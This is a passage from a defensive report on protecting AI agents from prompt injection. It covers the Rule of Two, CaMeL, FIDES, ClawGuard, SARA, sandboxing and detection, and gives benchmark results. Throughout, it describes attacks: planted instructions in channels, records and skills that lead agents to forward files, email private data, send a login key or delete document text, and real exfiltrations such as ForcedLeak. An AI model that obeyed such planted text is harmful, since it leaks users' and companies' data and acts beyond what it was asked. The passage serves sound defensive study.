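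According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the reported attacks of this kind, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. But people who connect tools from different sources may recreate the combination, and then no vendor can fix it. Even a single tool can supply all three features. One GitHub connector could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes.

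Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third feature to cover any action that changes something. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

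If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. For an email assistant, the developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real mail. To restrict C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have the user check each draft.

An agent can also switch between configurations. It might research a topic on the web, then permanently lose outside communication before it accesses internal systems.

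The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge whether a text is hostile. But each option takes away something people want from an email assistant, and Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule. The rule also does not stop an attacker from putting false information in the agent's answer.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, restricts individual pieces of data instead of the whole agent. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" design, in which one model plans and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text without access to tools.

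*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program has three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. The planning model never reads the channel.
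2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the first step. It stores the chat messages in a variable with labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which returns an email address. The address inherits the labels of the messages.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a piece of code that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. The message goes out only if the policy allows it.

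Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel with an instruction to forward the company's files. Even if the quarantined model's output follows the instruction, no files are forwarded, because the model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards files. The attacker can still get the model to return a false address for Bob.

A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message to that address, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address, which came from the same channel. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a similar case, in which a recipient's address stays untrusted because the quarantined model took it from an email. The labels record where an address came from but not whether it is correct, so the user would have to supply or approve the address.

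#### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, as long as the user's request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter are trustworthy.

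Protecting the data itself also requires labels and suitable policies. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and if the data has no labels, the plan sends the reply as intended. With labels, the software refuses to send it, but the refusal can still leak the notes if an attacker can see the arguments of refused calls.

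Labels that follow only data can also miss information revealed by the action itself. If a plan sends a message only when a private file mentions a merger, the recipient learns something about the file even if the message contains none of the file's text.

CaMeL checks policies one call at a time, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security agent that must get approval before disconnecting a computer. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL may spend a long time analysing the alert before it blocks the disconnection. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the possible paths through the program before any of it runs, and returns any plan that breaks a rule to the planner for repair. It can reject safe plans because it only approximates how loops behave.

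#### Passing text between protected agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. A database agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction to email the records to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the records as untrusted, and neither changed its plan.

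The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

The researchers address this gap by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Attacks therefore rarely got through the gap in these tests, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

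### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data and uses a quarantined model. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner chooses each step after the previous one has run.

One label records whether data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

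Two policies use these labels:

- A consequential action may run only if the agent chose it, and its arguments, in a trusted context.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Developers can apply either policy or both, and can relax them for particular arguments. For example, they might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body of a message.

FIDES hides untrusted tool output from the planner by replacing it with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have the quarantined model summarise it, without reading the contents. The planner can also read the contents, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the first policy blocks any later consequential action.

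A middle course is possible when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Suppose a user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer "true" or "false", and the planner reads only that answer. If it is "true", the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar. An attacker could add a false meeting, but one yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction to forward the mailbox. A company has to choose to accept this much outside influence, because the strict policy would block the event.

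FIDES guarantees that data does not flow directly to forbidden places, but, as with CaMeL, someone who observes which tools the agent calls may be able to infer a little about private data. The standard version checks tool calls but not answers to the user. Costa and colleagues say that developers can check answers too, which would matter in a product like Copilot, where EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an answer.

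#### Security and usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The benchmark's strongest attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES without policy checks, because the planner could still read untrusted text, and it never succeeded when the policy checks were on.

That zero is partly due to the set-up. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company must label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

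The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed. The last column is the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
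| Chat service | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables restores much of the usefulness that the policies remove, except in the travel tasks, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models should keep reducing errors in handling variables, but they still won't be able to complete tasks such as following payment instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to block.

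#### Asking the user less often

When an action is blocked, the software can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the usual comparison unfair to defences like FIDES. Many products without such a defence already ask before every consequential action, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary.

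In the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed with o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in total, and FIDES needed about 19. Without any approvals, the first agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, developed by the researchers who ran the comparison, completed 59.1%, because its planner is given the policies and can look for a way to complete the task that complies with them.

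Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsing the email authorises all ten, so the user has to notice any item an attacker has added.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject harmful actions, but they also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who receive frequent requests approve them without much thought, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study did. Fewer requests should help, but the remaining approvals are the weakest part of the guarantee.

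### Fixed rules at the tool call

A company can also check each action the agent proposes against fixed rules, without changing how the agent plans. An article from the publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an agent that approves invoices. Its rules set a limit of $50,000, require a person's approval above $10,000, and allow only registered suppliers. If planted text causes the agent to try to approve $1.2 million, the software rejects the action without having to determine why the agent proposed it.

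This works only if the action arrives in a fixed format with separate fields for the supplier and the amount. If the agent writes its request in ordinary prose, another model has to interpret it, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

Progent also works this way, and it still let some false data through in Choi and colleagues' tests. A false value can satisfy every rule, as a fake $9,000 invoice in the name of a registered supplier would here.

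#### Rules for a single task

Company-wide rules have to be loose enough to allow every job the agent does. ClawGuard (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for each task. Before the agent uses any tools, its model generates draft rules from the user's request alone, and the user can correct them. The company's rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, always take priority.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The rules allow the agent to read the blog's site and write to that folder, and forbid shell commands. One post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to a stranger. The agent proposes a command to do this, and ClawGuard blocks it both because it is a shell command and because it reads a protected folder. The agent then saves the summary. If an action is on neither the allowed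 nor the forbidden list, ClawGuard asks the user.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on web, operating-system and coding tasks. When it refused everything that needed approval, the agents kept 87.4% of their original task completion rate on average. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%. In the stricter setting, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its completion rate and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%, perhaps because stronger models write more precise rules.

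The defence was also less effective against instructions in skills and tool descriptions than against those in ordinary web content. Across the five models, it raised the share of skill attacks stopped from 56.7% to 86.7%. The researchers describe six attacks that still got through, although none succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, a document-editing skill contained an instruction, presented as company policy, to delete paragraphs about climate or diversity. The agent had permission to edit the document, so no rule about files or websites could stop the deletion.

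### Separating permission from the reason for an action

Rules written in advance can't list values that the agent discovers during a task. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to search before it knows which file to send. The search result may contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. Both the file's identifier and the stranger's address come from outside text, but the agent needs only the identifier to do what the user authorised.

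*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, which keeps the question of what prompted an action separate from the question of whether the agent may take it. SARA works as follows:

1. It turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients.
2. A model reads each tool output without the user's request and records any action the text proposes, including the values involved. An address in a contact list is ordinary data, but the same address in a request to forward a report becomes part of a proposed action.
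3. If any output has proposed an action, later calls with outside effects need full review. Each call must fit the contract and follow from earlier authorised steps, and every argument must have a legitimate source.

SARA records the actions an agent proposes. If an address from a proposed action turns up again in a later search result, the agent can still use it only if the user's request independently supports it. Turning off this recording raised attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini from 0.06% to 3.37%.

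According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is allowed to take there.

The SARA team ran several defences on the same attacks, using GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each cell gives the result for GPT-4o-mini first.

| Defence | AgentDojo, harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn, attack success |
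|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% / 87.7% | 15.8% / 33.3% | 65.0% / 79.0% | 16.1% / 30.9% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% / 71.7% | 0.1% / 0.3% | 25.3% / 49.4% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| ClawGuard | 68.8% / 84.1% | 4.5% / 7.0% | 52.2% / 65.5% | 4.3% / 6.6% |
| SARA | 66.7% / 81.2% | 0.1% / 0.6% | 56.0% / 67.1% | 0.2% / 0.6% |

SARA stops nearly as many attacks as CaMeL and keeps far more of the agent's usefulness, but it relies on models' judgements and so offers no formal guarantee. Attacks adapted to SARA might succeed much more often than these fixed ones did, whereas better wording would not add a step to a CaMeL program.

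It is uncertain how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Li and colleagues found that it completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with GPT-4o, whereas the SARA team found that it completed 25–49% of 141 tasks. ClawGuard also did worse here than in its developers' tests, where no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Its developers used newer models, which resisted almost all of those attacks even without ClawGuard.

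These defences also need more computation. On attacked AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL and SARA each used about twice as many input tokens as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was much slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt.

### Sandboxes and egress control

A rule can allow or forbid running a program, but it can't control what the program does once it starts. A company whose agents write code therefore also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files, accounts and connections the agent needs. Meta suggests running a web research agent in a browser with no saved logins. A hijacked agent could still visit a malicious page, but it could not use that browser to open the user's mailbox.

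Egress control usually relies on a list of approved sites, and the list has to stay accurate. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. They planted instructions in a form for sales enquiries, and the agent read them when an employee later asked it to process the enquiry. The agent then sent customer data to an outside site, which the filter allowed because the site was on Salesforce's approved list. According to O'Reilly, the site's registration had expired and the researchers had bought the name for about five dollars.

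Developers can also restrict which full web addresses an agent can open. Meta suggests allowing only addresses that a trusted source returned, and none that the agent built itself. This would stop thefts like ShadowLeak, where the agent put stolen data into the address. The agent's choice among existing links could still reveal some information, but much less than an address it built.

### Hard and soft boundaries

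Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* divides defences into hard and soft boundaries. Ordinary software enforces a hard boundary, such as a rule that Copilot never displays images from its answers. Soft boundaries, such as text classifiers and safety training, rely on a model's judgement. An attacker needs a software bug to get past a hard boundary, but some input will always defeat a soft one.

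Zenity sells agent security, so it benefits from persuading companies that a model's built-in safeguards are not enough. Its main example still supports the distinction, because Comet's block on local files doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Zenity says Perplexity fixed one gap in the block on the day it received the report.

ForcedLeak shows that a hard boundary can also fail without a software bug, because someone approved the wrong destination. Many systems also combine hard enforcement with steps that depend on a model or a person. ClawGuard enforces its rules in ordinary software, but a model proposes the rules and a hurried user may accept them. FIDES enforces its policies reliably only if someone has labelled the data correctly.

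Hard boundaries also make agents less useful, and Zenity Labs describes vendors removing them under pressure to attract users. Microsoft, for example, once restricted Copilot by removing the links it generated, and Anthropic was slow to let Claude browse the web.

### What detection still adds

An attacker can still misuse any action the restrictions allow. The attacker can make an agent that edits documents insert false statements, or make one that emails colleagues send them a fraudulent request. A detector can look for unusual sequences of permitted actions or check whether an edit matches what the user asked for.

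Detection can also warn a company that someone is attacking it. A refused action is a useful clue, but FIDES and ClawGuard also refuse many harmless actions, so most refusals may be unrelated to attacks. A refusal deserves more attention if a classifier also flagged the text the agent read just before it.

After an attack, records help investigators work out what happened. ClawGuard logs each call it reviews, with its decision and the time. Labels could show which email supplied a suspicious value, and the company could then search for other agents that had read the same email.

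A quick warning can reduce the harm from a theft even after the data has gone. Zenity argues that detection this late is not security, which is right in the sense that it cannot prevent the theft. But if an agent has leaked a password, the owner may be able to change it before the attacker uses it. After Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, a new password would not have been enough, because the agent had also changed the sharing settings and the victim would have needed to know that.

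Some agents work in the background with nobody available to ask, so Meta hopes that oversight agents might eventually give the approvals its rule requires. An agent with all three risky properties would then depend once more on a model's ability to recognise an attack.
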